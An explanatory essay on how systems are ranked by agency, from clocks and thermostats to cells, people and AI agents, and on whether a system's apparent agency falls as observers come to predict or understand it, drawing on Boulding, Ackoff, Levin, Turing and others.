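# Classifying systems by agency, and why apparent agency can fall as a system is better understood

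## What it means to call a system an agent

Agency is the capacity to act towards goals. Philosophers, biologists, psychologists and computer scientists apply the word to people, animals, single cells, companies, robots and, more recently, AI programs sold as "agents". Most people would credit a person with a great deal of agency, a dog with somewhat less, a thermostat with very little and a clock with none. These judgements are hard to justify because they seem to depend partly on the thing itself and partly on how much the person judging knows about it.

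Suppose a woman types her colleague's surname, Thier, into a word processor, and the program changes it to "Their". She types it again and the program changes it again. After the fourth time, she swears at the program, which seems to her determined to get its way. The programmer who wrote the correction feature sees a bug. The feature replaces any word missing from its dictionary with the closest word in the dictionary. He forgot to add a rule that leaves a word alone once the user has restored it, so he adds one.

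The word processor example involves two claims. The first is that systems can be ranked by how much agency they have, and the second is that an observer ranks a system lower as they come to understand it. A system's apparent agency is the degree of agency that a given observer attributes to it, and the word processor has more apparent agency for the user than for the programmer. Both claims are plausible, but the first needs a scale, and the second needs an account of what "understand" means and what exactly is supposed to fall.

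### Systems, feedback, goals and agents

Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, use "system" loosely for anything whose parts work together to perform some function. On their account, every agent is a system, but many systems are not agents. Their simplest biological example of an agent is the larva of a sponge, which has only a precursor of a nervous system but swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place to anchor on a reef. A grain of sand in the same current might trace the same path, but only the larva counts as a minimal agent, because it uses information from outside and its own resources to get something done.

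A system has feedback when the results of its actions return to it as input and change what it does next. A thermostat switches the heating on, the room warms, and the thermostat detects the warmth and switches the heating off. When Chai and Railton discuss learning, they mean a more demanding kind of feedback, in which a system compares what happened with what it expected and then revises its expectations. An ordinary thermostat does not learn in this sense, because it corrects the room's temperature without changing the rule it follows.

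A goal is a state that a system acts to bring about or to keep. Most of the difficulty is in deciding whether a system is acting to do so. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, point out that an observer can describe anything with an output as if it had a goal: a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, and a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° has the goal of 20°. They support this with a result from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer from a system's behaviour what reward it is maximising. If the reward is zero whatever the system does, every action is equally good, so this reward fits any behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore can't determine the goal. The observer has to add some principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, that rules out trivial answers.

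One natural way to test for agency is to disturb the system and see how it responds. *Comparison of terms related to agency*, a wiki page that collects tests of this kind, includes how well a system keeps working when its environment changes. A rock rolling down a slope stops when it hits a wall, whereas a working thermostat runs the heating for longer when someone opens a window in winter. The test is good enough for most purposes, but someone still has to decide which disturbances count, since no thermostat copes with a power cut. Choices like this lead Abel and colleagues to say that having a goal is relative to the observer's assumptions.

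*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) reports that definitions of "agent" roughly agree that, at minimum, an agent acts on its own behalf in some environment, guided by goals or norms. Abel and colleagues give four conditions. The system has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, it is the source of its own actions (like a bird flapping its wings, but unlike a wall struck by a wrecking ball), it has a goal, and it adjusts what it does in light of that goal. A thermostat arguably meets all four conditions.

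Definitions of an agent differ in ways that affect which systems qualify. *A Systematic Approach to Autonomous Agents* (Dodig-Crnkovic and Burgin, 2024) collects several. The one from Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook covers anything that "can be viewed as" perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. This doesn't require goals, and it refers to how an observer could view the system. Franklin and Graesser's definition requires the system to pursue "its own agenda", which might exclude a thermostat whose owner chose the temperature. It might also exclude most present AI agents, since, as Chai and Railton note, humans mostly supply the end goal (the passenger names the destination) and the system works out the sub-goals. The broader usage, which counts a goal regardless of who set it, is more useful for comparing machines with organisms, because the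 narrower one rules the machines out by definition.

None of this yet yields a ranking, and Chai and Railton doubt that a single scale exists beyond the most basic cases. They list seven capacities: representing the environment and oneself, having goals, forming expectations about the value of possible actions, choosing between them, planning over time, learning from feedback, and doing all this without outside control. Each comes in degrees, so an agent has seven scores. One agent clearly outranks another if it scores at least as high on every capacity and higher on at least one. Otherwise, the ranking depends on how much weight each capacity gets. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room may score higher than the sponge larva on learning but lower on another capacity, in which case the list alone doesn't determine which has more agency. Rankings that seem obvious, such as person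 above larva, are probably those where one system scores higher on nearly every capacity. Whether the familiar ranking from clockwork to thermostat to living cell to agent is of this kind depends on what each step adds.

### Autonomy, intelligence and consciousness

Three related ideas are often used in place of agency. The first is autonomy, which is how far a system operates without human direction. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an AI agent that runs in the background all day, doing large volumes of sums unsupervised, with a calculator as its only tool. In the paper's terms, it has high autonomy and low agency, because it can do so little. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. The example relies on a particular definition of agency as the range of actions open to a system,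 and one could object that taking away an agent's web browser makes it weaker without making it any less of an agent. A wall clock is a clearer example of autonomy without agency, because it runs unattended for years but pursues no goals.

Researchers often use autonomy as a stand-in for agency. *Active Inference* (2026) observes that schemes of autonomy levels, including the one for self-driving cars, serve as shorthand for agency, and argues that autonomy and goal-directedness cannot fully replace the concept. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) uses "agent" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably, explaining that autonomy is the only component of agency its experiments vary. That is reasonable for an experiment, but the results are about autonomy, and they extend to agency in general only if the two vary together.

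Intelligence is, roughly, skill at solving problems. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins, is very skilled in its own field. But Chai and Railton note that people do not typically count such programs as agents, because they take no actions beyond predicting and categorising. The sponge larva is the reverse case, with agency but little intelligence. Chai and Railton still think intelligence and agency are closely linked, because acting and then getting an unexpected result is a powerful way to learn. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, for example, reached championship strength at chess and Go by playing against itself. Abel and colleagues more cautiously say that the relation between intelligence and agency is not yet well understood.

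Consciousness, meaning having experiences, is not one of the seven capacities. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the robot vacuum has some claim to being an agent, since it maps the room and switches itself on and off as the dust level varies. One can agree with them without supposing that the vacuum feels anything.

### Three kinds of understanding

Understanding a system can mean knowing what it will do next (move prediction), where its behaviour will end up (outcome prediction), or which parts and processes produce that behaviour (mechanistic understanding). People constantly conflate these when discussing agency, and a strong chess program shows how much they can differ.

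Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, discusses Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers had mechanistic understanding: they knew that it searched through possible continuations, estimated how good each available move was for winning, and played the one with the highest estimate. They also had a fair degree of outcome prediction, since they expected it to steer the game towards a win. But they lacked move prediction. If they could have said in advance where Deep Blue would play, they could have played those moves themselves and been as good as Deep Blue, which they were not. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds the qualification "without machine aid", because anyone with a copy of the program can run it to find its moves. The obstacle was therefore the amount of calculation, not a hidden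 ingredient in the program. The argument also does not apply to a very simple game such as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best play.

Arbital argues that, for an observer with limited computing power, predicting an outcome is different from predicting a long string of moves. Suppose the observer is playing chess against Deep Blue and, before each of its moves, assigns a probability to every legal move. If there are twenty and she has no idea which it will choose, she can give each 5%. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves by drawing at random from her probabilities. She has the same expectations about both programs' moves on any single turn, yet she expects Deep Blue to win and has no such confidence in RandomBlue. If Deep Blue plays a move she thought unlikely, she concludes that it found something she had missed and lowers her estimate of her own chances, whereas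 if RandomBlue does so, she concludes that it drew a bad move and raises her estimate. She therefore knows something about Deep Blue that her probabilities leave out, which is that it selects moves for their contribution to winning. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out the whole game from the position and the code, so for her, predicting the outcome would be no different from predicting the moves.

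*Belief in Intelligence*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives an example outside chess. A friend is driving him to the airport in a city he does not know. He cannot predict which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he is confident that they will arrive. He can be confident without knowing where the journey starts, as long as he knows that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the roads. However, a marble dropped into a bowl also comes to rest at the same place from any starting point, so a predictable end with unpredictable steps is not enough to show that a system is an agent.

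People can also predict what a system will do without understanding its mechanism. Someone who plays a video game often enough learns that a guard always turns left at the door, and she can exploit this without knowing how the code works. Engineers can also understand a mechanism they have built and still fail to foresee its behaviour, as in a case described by Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*. Adaptive controllers, which adjust their own model of the machinery they regulate, sometimes ran smoothly for a long time, burst into oscillation and then settled down again. During the smooth period, the incoming signal varied too little for the controller to estimate its model's coefficients, so they drifted. The oscillation made the signal more varied, which allowed the controller to recover. An operator who had not seen this before would have found it incomprehensible,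 much as the user found her word processor.

The claim that apparent agency falls with understanding is therefore three claims, one for each kind of understanding, and they do not seem equally plausible. People often predict outcomes by assuming the system has a goal, so better outcome prediction can easily accompany greater apparent agency. As a chess program improves, observers become more certain of the result and less certain of the next move. Mechanistic understanding can either weaken or support the appearance of agency. It led the programmer to stop thinking of the word processor as stubborn, but it also justified Deep Blue's programmers in believing that their program was, in an abstract sense, trying to win. Move prediction is the most likely of the three to lower apparent agency, though a predictable system may still be pursuing a goal.

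### Two ways in which agency might fall

"Agency falls as understanding grows" can mean that people attribute less agency to a system once they understand it, or that the system had less agency than people had thought. Experiments on people can support the first claim, which is about psychology, but they cannot establish the second, which is about agency itself. Even if everyone stopped calling a system an agent after learning how it works, they might all be mistaken.

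The word processor example shows how apparent agency can differ from actual agency. The user thought that the program opposed her, but the programmer knows it didn't, because nothing in the code represents her or her wishes. The feature does move text towards the words in its dictionary, though, and does so again each time she reverses the change. If that was a very small degree of agency before the programmer read the code, it is hard to see how reading it could have removed that agency. He may well stop describing the program as an agent, and he would then be lowering his attribution of agency further than the facts require.

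This last step assumes that there is a fact about the system to get right. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) looks for such a fact in how much a system's processing of its input depends on its own earlier states and outputs, and proposes this dependence as a necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, condition for agency. This property would be the same for every observer. Abel and colleagues hold instead that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame, meaning a choice of where the system's boundary lies, which variables count as causes, what counts as a real goal and what counts as adapting. On that view, the user and the programmer could disagree without either being wrong, because they have adopted different frames. The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a formal proof to later work.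 Which answer is right depends on whether agency is the observer's ignorance, a pattern that helps prediction or a fact about cause and effect.

Whether agency belongs to a system or only reflects an observer's poor understanding of it affects how people should judge the risk of AI systems. Chai and Railton treat agency as a distinctive source of risk because a system that pursues a goal has to find plans and sub-goals that its user could not fully specify in advance, and because a system such as a driverless car must sometimes choose in a split second, with no time to consult anyone. Williams and Yampolskiy treat poor understanding as a risk factor in its own right. They score a system's observability from 0, for a complete black box, to 5, for a system whose relevant workings are trivial to understand, and they note that a process that looks complex to an inexperienced operator can come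 to look simple with practice. If agency is only a name for what the observer has failed to understand, an assessor who scores both agency and observability has counted one thing twice, and studying the system will improve both scores. If agency belongs to the system, studying it will not change its capacity to pursue a goal, even if it comes to look like plain machinery.

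## Clockwork, thermostat, open system, agent: what each step adds

A wall clock, a thermostat, a living cell and a person often stand for four steps of increasing agency. A clock follows a fixed course of motion, a thermostat corrects errors by feedback, a cell maintains itself, and a person chooses actions in pursuit of goals. Higher steps do not always include the capacities of lower ones, so the ranking can depend on how much weight each capacity gets. For example, a candle flame maintains itself without controlling anything, and a chess program chooses moves but does nothing to keep itself in existence.

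Boulding (1956), in *General Systems Theory*, set out nine levels of system. The lower three steps here, clockwork, thermostat and open system, are his second, third and fourth. Boulding was an economist who worried that specialists could no longer understand one another. He hoped a common list would help them borrow each other's theories and notice where theories were missing, much as chemists had used the periodic table to see which elements to look for.

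| Level | What is typical of it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Static structure | Atoms in a crystal, the anatomy of an animal |
| 2. Clockwork | Predetermined motion | The solar system, levers, steam engines |
| 3. Thermostat | Control by means of information | Thermostats, the body's regulation of its internal state |
| 4. Open system | Self-maintenance through exchange with the surroundings | Cells and, in a very simple form, flames and rivers |
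| 5. Genetic-societal | Division of labour among cells, growth to a blueprint | Plants |
| 6. Animal | Mobility, goal-directed behaviour, specialised senses | Animals |
| 7. Human | Self-consciousness, language | Individual people |
| 8. Social organisation | Roles connected by communication | Human organisations and societies |
| 9. Transcendental | Ultimate and unknowable things | Questions that have no answers |

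"Agent" is not one of Boulding's nine levels. He first lists goal-directed behaviour as characteristic at the animal level, so an "agent" step placed straight after the cell covers his animals and people but leaves plants without an obvious place. The four-step version is best read as part of Boulding's list with "agent" added as the top step. Williams, in a 2021 master's thesis with the same title as his article with Yampolskiy, also draws on open systems theory, but he rates AI systems on separate scales, such as autonomy and goal complexity, instead of using the four steps.

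### Fixed motion and feedback

Boulding's clockwork level is broader than its name suggests. It includes most systems that physics and chemistry describe, as well as systems that settle into an equilibrium, like a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. No part of the marble registers how far it is from the bottom, although its return after a push looks a little like correction.

*Feedback is central to agency*, an online essay, illustrates the step up from clockwork with a driverless car. If the engineers know the car's exact starting point, its destination and its route, they can program every turn in advance. This no longer works once there are other vehicles on the road in unknown positions, and the car then needs sensors whose readings change how it drives.

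Suppose it is 5 °C outside, and a room loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the outside air. At 20 °C the room loses 1,500 watts, half the output of its 3,000-watt heater. A timer that runs the heater for ten minutes in every twenty will therefore keep the room at about 20 °C. The timer is clockwork, because it follows its schedule whatever the temperature.

If a thermostat set to 20 °C replaces the timer, the heater comes on when the room cools to 19.5 °C and goes off when it warms to 20.5 °C. This switching band of half a degree on either side of the set value keeps tiny fluctuations around 20 °C from switching the heater on and off constantly. If a surplus of 1,500 watts warms the room by a tenth of a degree per minute, the temperature takes about ten minutes to climb through the band and about ten minutes to fall back. The thermostat then runs the heater on practically the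 same schedule as the timer, and someone who watched only the heater could not tell which device controlled it.

The difference appears when someone opens the window slightly and the heat loss rises to 150 watts per degree. At 20 °C, the room now loses 2,250 watts. With the heater on, the surplus is only 750 watts, so the temperature takes about twenty minutes to climb through the band. With the heater off, it falls back in just under seven. Under the thermostat, the heater therefore runs three-quarters of the time, and the room stays at about 20 °C. Under the timer, the heater still supplies an average of 1,500 watts, so the room cools to 15 °C, where it loses heat at the same rate.

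| Window | Heat lost per degree | Room with timer | Room with thermostat | Time the thermostat has the heater on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut | 100 watts | 20 °C | about 20 °C | 50% |
| Slightly open | 150 watts | 15 °C | about 20 °C | 75% |
| Wide open | 250 watts | 11 °C | 17 °C | 100% |

With the window wide open, the room would need 3,750 watts to stay at 20 °C, more than the heater can supply. The thermostat keeps the heater on continuously, but the room settles at 17 °C. This illustrates Boulding's point that a control system maintains its equilibrium "within limits".

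He also explains why a thermostat is more than a marble in a bowl. The bowl's shape determines where the marble comes to rest, so moving that point requires a different bowl. The thermostat will hold any temperature on its dial. If the owner sets it to 22 °C, the heater runs about 57% of the time with the window shut, and nobody has to calculate that figure. To get 22 °C from the timer, someone would have to calculate the heat loss, schedule the heater to run for roughly eleven minutes in every twenty, and do both again whenever the weather changed.

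In Boulding's account, a thermostat responds to the difference between a recorded value and an ideal one. A thermostat with a lamp beneath it may therefore leave the heater off because it registers 20 °C, even though the rest of the room is at 15 °C. It controls its own reading, and it controls the room's temperature only as long as that reading is accurate.

A commenter on the online essay *Agency is bugs and uncertainty* suggests another criterion, that a system has a purpose only if it spends energy on its task. A ball in a bowl returns to the centre using the energy of the push that displaced it, whereas a dog that follows its master uses its own. This criterion separates the ball from the heating system, which burns fuel to get back to 20 °C. But a clock also spends stored energy, from a spring or a battery, and it lacks feedback, so spending energy works better as a minimum requirement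 for purpose than as a definition of it.

### Self-maintenance

A thermostat can sit in a drawer for a year and still be a thermostat. Most cells would not survive a year cut off from their surroundings, because a cell keeps its structure only by taking in material and energy and getting rid of waste. Boulding thinks an atom can presumably exist without this exchange, but that even the simplest organism cannot.

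A system that maintains itself can be harmed when its regulation fails. Somebody sets a thermostat to 20 °C for their own comfort, and if the room falls to 10 °C, the people in it suffer but the thermostat is unharmed. A cell, however, shrivels or bursts when its internal balance of salt and water goes badly wrong. Its "set values" are therefore not arbitrary, and an observer can say that some states are bad for the cell without asking what anybody wants from it.

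Boulding is less sure about this level than the list suggests. He accepts that atoms and molecules maintain themselves in something like the same way, and he calls flames and rivers open systems "of a very simple kind". He also wonders whether self-reproduction, which he links closely to self-maintenance, might be more primitive, since genes and viruses may be able to reproduce without being open systems. He does not think it important to say exactly where life begins, but these borderline cases matter for a ranking of agency because a river has nothing that most people would call a goal.

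A candle flame's heat melts the wax, which rises up the wick and burns, producing more heat. This is feedback in a loose sense, since an effect of the flame returns to it as fuel. However, nothing in the flame records a value and compares it with a target. If the wax runs low, the flame does nothing to find more and goes out. So although the flame can go out, it lacks the control that would help keep it burning.

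### Choosing actions towards a goal

The top step is the hardest to define, because "choice" could mean anything from a bacterium changing direction to a person changing career. Russell Ackoff's *Towards a System of Systems Concepts* (1971) gives one of the more careful accounts. Ackoff worked in management science and was mainly interested in organisations, but his definitions apply to any system.

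Ackoff puts the thermostat in his lowest class, state-maintaining systems. Such a system reacts differently to different events, but it can react to any given event in only one way, and all its reactions lead back to the same state. Whenever the reading falls to 19.5 °C, the heater comes on. A goal-seeking system can respond to the same event in different ways until it gets a particular result. For example, a rat that finds one arm of a maze blocked can try another. Ackoff says that such a system, unlike the thermostat, has a choice of behaviour.

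He puts purposive systems above these. They pursue several goals that have something in common. His example is a computer that can play more than one game: its goal in each is to win, but an outside instruction usually determines which game it plays. Purposeful systems are at the top. They can change their goals even when their circumstances stay the same, so they choose ends as well as means. Human beings are the most familiar case. *Ackoff's ideas*, a commentary on his work, sorts the classes by how much the system can choose. A state-maintaining system has no optional activities, a purposive system defines its activities but has fixed aims, and a purposeful system also defines its aims.

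Whether any machine belongs in the highest class depends on how strictly one reads the definition. SEBoK's *Purposeful (glossary)* (2025), from a reference work for systems engineers, cites Ackoff in defining a purposeful system as one that is free to determine its own goals. It then counts "sufficiently complex machines" as purposeful, alongside humans, and mentions that such systems can be given a problem to solve. But Ackoff's game-playing computer is also given a problem, and he puts it one class lower. A machine that works out its own sub-goals in pursuit of an end its user has chosen has some freedom over means, but it would need more than that to be purposeful in Ackoff's sense.

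An older classification uses "purposeful" much more generously. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, divided behaviour in a series of steps, each splitting one of the groups left by the step before:

- Active behaviour draws on energy from the object itself, whereas passive behaviour does not. A thrown stone is passive.
- Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a goal. A clock's movement is orderly but not purposeful, because there is no final condition towards which it moves. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful.
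- Purposeful behaviour may or may not use feedback. A frog strikes at a fly so fast that it cannot correct the movement once it has begun, while the torpedo keeps correcting its course.
- Behaviour with feedback may or may not be predictive. An amoeba follows the source that attracts it. A cat chasing a mouse heads for where the mouse is going to be.
- Prediction comes in different orders, depending on how many things have to be extrapolated. To hit a moving target with a stone, a person has to anticipate the paths of both the target and the stone.

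According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The device was unsuccessful, but the work led Wiener to think of purpose as negative feedback, in which a system acts to reduce the gap between the current state and its goal.

The 1943 division fits the four steps badly in two places. First, it treats feedback as a way of subdividing purpose, so the frog's strike has a goal but no correction, whereas the four-step list puts correction before purpose. Second, it omits self-maintenance. Rosenblueth and colleagues deliberately studied only the relation between an object's output (any change it produces in its surroundings) and its input (any outside event that modifies it), and left out its internal organisation. A torpedo and a shark could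 therefore fall into the same class, even though only the shark has to eat to maintain itself.

Biologists and philosophers who start from living things tend to treat self-maintenance as essential to agency. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) gives three conditions. An agent must have individuality, meaning that it produces the distinction between itself and its surroundings. It must be a source of activity, rather than just being pushed around by its surroundings. And it must regulate this activity according to its own norms. A bacterium swimming towards sugar plausibly meets all three conditions, because it builds its own membrane, powers its own swimming, and gets sugar that helps keep it alive.

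A thermostat meets these conditions much less well. An engineer decides whether the heater, the wiring or the room counts as part of "the system", and the norm of 20 °C is the owner's. The conditions resemble the four that Abel and colleagues list, and the main difference is the words "of its own". Like Franklin and Graesser's "own agenda", those words count against both the thermostat and Deep Blue, however well Deep Blue plays chess.

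An agent's own norms cannot all be about staying alive, though. A person on hunger strike is acting against her own survival, and she is plainly an agent. But if other norms count, we need an account of what makes a norm the system's own. Upbringing gives people many of their values, just as training gives an AI system many of its dispositions. One could reply that people's values are their own because they can question what they were taught, but that ability is closer to Ackoff's requirement than to anything a bacterium does.

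*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) applies a minimum test for being an agent to several example systems, and the thermostat fails. It gets partial credit for feedback because it senses the effect of its own switching, but it only compares the temperature with the setpoint and never revises anything. The paper classes it as a "delegated system", not a "delegated agent". This seems right for ordinary thermostats. But an adaptive controller does revise its model of the machinery, so requiring revision would put the boundary somewhere among the more elaborate controllers, and few people would call an adaptive controller an agent for that reason alone.

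*Agency as Internal Control* (2024) explains goal-directed behaviour by spatial fields outside the thing they direct, and ties agency to how much hierarchical structure the agent has inside it. On such a view, the light in the water could account for much of the sponge larva's direction, while the larva's agency would depend on its internal organisation. The amount of internal hierarchy could be a single scale, but it would measure something different from Ackoff's freedom to choose goals.

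"Agent" can therefore refer to quite different levels. Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions admit a bacterium, while people are the clearest members of Ackoff's highest class. A program that plans its own route to a goal supplied by its user passes Ackoff's test for goal-seeking but fails the requirement that an agent have norms of its own. The claim that a system has "reached the level of an agent" is vague unless the speaker specifies which definition they mean.

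### Ordering systems by how to change them

In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), the biologist Michael Levin proposes ordering systems by persuadability, meaning what it takes to change their behaviour. Someone who wants to change what a mechanical clock does has to alter its parts. With a thermostat, they only need to change the set value, and they don't have to know anything about the wiring. An animal can learn from rewards and punishments, and a person may change course after hearing a good argument.

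The further along this order a system is, the less an outsider needs to know about its mechanism, because the system makes more of the necessary changes itself. A dog trainer doesn't know which connections in the dog's brain have to change, but the brain changes them anyway. Levin also treats a system's place in the order as something to find out by experiment. One tries different methods to see which gives the most prediction and control for the effort, rather than assuming that only brains can learn.

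Levin asks the same question of every system, which is an advantage over the four steps. His approach also ranks some systems differently. A flame, for example, has no set value to adjust and cannot be trained, so changing it means changing the wick, the fuel or the air. This puts it beside the clock and below the thermostat, where most people would put it if they were thinking about agency.

Ordering systems by persuadability raises two difficulties. First, the easiest way to change a system depends partly on who is changing it. A user has to persuade a chatbot with words, while its developer can retrain it. Second, this order need not agree with one based on self-maintenance. A written argument can greatly change a language model's answers, which would place the model far towards the human end, yet the model does nothing comparable to a cell's constant rebuilding of itself. Levin would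 not see this as a problem, since he expects machines to occupy many positions along the order. Someone who agrees with Barandiaran and colleagues would think that the model ranks high without being an agent at all.

### Whether the steps form one scale

The four steps combine at least three criteria. If they are separated, and several systems are scored on each, the ranking looks like this:

| System | Corrects errors by feedback | Maintains itself | Chooses actions towards a goal |
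|---|---|---|---|
| Wall clock | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No |
| Candle flame | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | To a small degree |
| Chess program | Yes | No | Yes |
| Person | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These systems form what mathematicians call a partial order, which can leave some pairs unranked. The clock ranks below everything else, and the person ranks at least as high as everything else on every criterion. But the thermostat and the flame each have something the other lacks, as do the bacterium and the chess program. The familiar sequence of clock, thermostat, cell and person is one path through this order, and it looks like a single scale because of the examples chosen. Clock, flame, cell and person would be an equally good path, in which self-maintenance comes before control.

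Defenders of Boulding can reply that he describes his list as a hierarchy of complexity among theories, which corresponds only roughly to the complexity of the things they describe. He never meant to rank the things themselves by a single property. A theory of clockwork needs equations of motion. A theory of thermostats must also describe information about errors, and a theory of cells must add the exchange of material and energy. On this reading, the flame is consistent with the hierarchy, because it is a very simple member of a class whose typical member, the cell, requires more theory than a thermostat.

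This is a fair account of what Boulding was doing, and it answers the charge that he made an elementary mistake, but it doesn't show that every open system is more complex than every control system. A theory of candle flames uses chemistry and the physics of heat but not set values or recorded errors, so it doesn't contain the theory of thermostats. Boulding says only that each level includes the lower ones "in a sense".

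More importantly, Boulding's list ranks systems by how much theory they require, not by how much agency they have. It reasonably puts social organisations above individual people, since a theory of a company has to include its staff, but this does not mean that a company has more agency than the people who work there. Groups may sometimes have agency of their own. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) argues that AI agents, each with an internal loop of acting, sensing and adapting, can interact with people and with one another so that the whole has a type of collective agency, even though the processes inside each agent are much simpler. But this has to be shown for each group, because a group's place on Boulding's list does not establish that it has agency.

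The history of machines since 1956 also suggests that the levels are more independent than they look. Boulding thought people were a long way from building a machine that maintained itself as a true open system, and found it almost inconceivable that they would build one that could write a poem. Language models now write poems, but they depend on people to supply their electricity and replace their hardware. Engineers have reproduced some of what Boulding associated with the human level without first reproducing what he associated with the cell.

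Boulding's list is still useful for thinking about what happens when someone comes to understand a system, because it separates the system from the theory an observer applies to it. He complained that the economics of his time was largely a clockwork theory of human society, but he thought that anyone trying to manage an economy would do better if they knew some economics. A simple theory can predict a complicated system fairly well, but its success doesn't show that the system is simple. If a regular customer buys the same newspaper at eight every morning, a shopkeeper can predict him about as well as she can predict a clock, but unlike a clock, he would go to another shop if hers were shut.

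Boulding also suggests why the higher levels are hard to predict. He says an animal responds less to each stimulus than to an "image", an organised picture of its surroundings built from earlier information. Most new information barely alters the image, but occasionally a small piece reorganises it and the animal's behaviour changes dramatically. An observer who sees only the stimulus and the response will often be surprised. Very roughly, then, systems become more surprising from clock to person, which might be part of why this seems so natural as an order of agency. The match is far from exact, however. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, is clockwork in Boulding's sense, but nobody can predict its swings for long from most energetic starts.

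## The view that agency reflects the observer's ignorance

People might rank a person above a clock in agency partly because the person surprises them more. A bolder view is that we call something an agent only because we cannot explain or predict what it does, and that we would stop if we could. This would explain why the user saw an opponent in her word processor where the programmer saw a bug. It would also explain why people struggle to agree on a criterion for agency, since they would be searching the system for something that is in the observer.

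### Turing's remark and the AI effect

Alan Turing suggested something similar about intelligence in a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. He thought we have little temptation to see intelligence in something if we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if there seems to be little plan behind it.

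Turing had tried something like this with chess. One player was a "paper machine", a person with pencil and paper who followed written rules exactly as a computer would. He reported that someone who played both it and an ordinary opponent might find it quite hard to tell which was which. He also said that playing against a paper machine felt like a contest with something alive. Unlike the opponent, whoever wrote the rules would know where each move came from.

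Some readers think Turing was warning that prejudice can distort our judgements of machines. Others think he meant that the observer's response is part of what intelligence is, much as some philosophers think that looking red to normal viewers is part of being red. Even on the second reading, the observer's ignorance is not enough to make a machine intelligent. Turing later wrote that machines often surprised him because he had done his calculations in a hurry, and he accepted that such surprises might have nothing to do with whether a machine could originate anything. He was inclined to say that a machine had originated something only when it did something interesting that nobody had anticipated.

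The "AI effect" is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. People used to treat playing chess, recognising speech and interpreting images as signs of intelligence, but many now treat them as routine computation. The roboticist Rodney Brooks observed in 2002 that once people understand a system, they often call it "just computation". Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote a program in 1961 that could beat people at five-in-a-row, went further and proposed measuring the success of an "artificially intelligent" program by the percentage of observers it fooled, multiplied by how long they took to catch on.

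The AI effect is weaker evidence for the ignorance view than it seems. Most people who stopped being impressed by chess programs could not have explained how one works, so their opinion changed because a machine had succeeded rather than because they understood it. The change may also have been reasonable. If someone believed that only a general reasoner could play chess well, Deep Blue's success showed that they were wrong about chess. The effect also concerns intelligence rather than agency, and the two do not always go together.

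### Game characters, bugs and tornadoes

*Agency is bugs and uncertainty*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, defines agency as the capacity to act and make choices. The author guesses that agency is, in many cases, "a manifestation of the observer's inability to explain and predict". For example, some computer-controlled characters in a video game seem smart at first, but seem to have less agency as the player learns what they will do.

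A commenter on the post describes the same thing happening between people. After the commenter became good at *Super Smash Bros. Brawl*, a fighting game, playing against friends began to feel like playing against the computer. A friend thrown off a ledge would always jump, and the commenter would be waiting. But the best player in the state could predict the commenter in the same way. While they watched a replay together, the better player pointed out several of the commenter's habits and said, "you play like a robot, in a bad way". As the ignorance view predicts, the commenter seemed like a machine only to the observer who could predict the commenter's moves, while remaining a formidable opponent to others.

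In another example from the post, a nurse told the author that nurses learn not to get upset with difficult patients, and to treat them more like an algorithm that needs debugging. This supports the view less well, because a nurse can follow the advice without learning anything more about the patient. She changes how she deals with him, perhaps because, as one commenter suggests, an impersonal approach works better when blame will not change someone's behaviour.

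*Agency is bugs and uncertainty* ties apparent agency to a kind of ignorance close to Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which a person cannot make a useful prediction, even a probabilistic one. For example, a man running from a tornado may well feel that it is after him if it ends up heading for him whichever way he turns. Someone who rolls a die is less ignorant than this. They do not know which number will come up, but they know that each has a one-in-six chance and that 600 rolls will produce about a hundred sixes, which the paper counts as a successful prediction.

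But the man can predict that the tornado will follow him. If it wandered off in a direction he had not foreseen, he would be just as wrong about its path, but he would feel relieved rather than hunted. In the terms used earlier, he lacks move prediction but has, or thinks he has, outcome prediction, and the tornado seems to have a purpose because of both.

In the comments, someone objected that a tornado would not keep following a person by chance, so one that did would be evidence that something was steering it. The author replied that the runner's own movements might disturb the air and draw the tornado after him without his realising. The objector thought this too improbable to take seriously, and for a tornado it is. But a plastic bag caught in the air behind a lorry does follow the lorry for a while, with nothing steering it. An observer who knew nothing about air currents could reasonably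 but wrongly suspect a purpose.

Another commenter proposes a more exact version of the view, based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something. In this version, we assign a mind to a system when the system is more complex than its goal. For example, stating Deep Blue's goal takes little more than the rules of chess, but describing the machinery that pursues it takes far longer. For a thermostat, "keep the room at about 20 °C" is hardly shorter than "turn the heater on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C", so mentioning the goal adds little.

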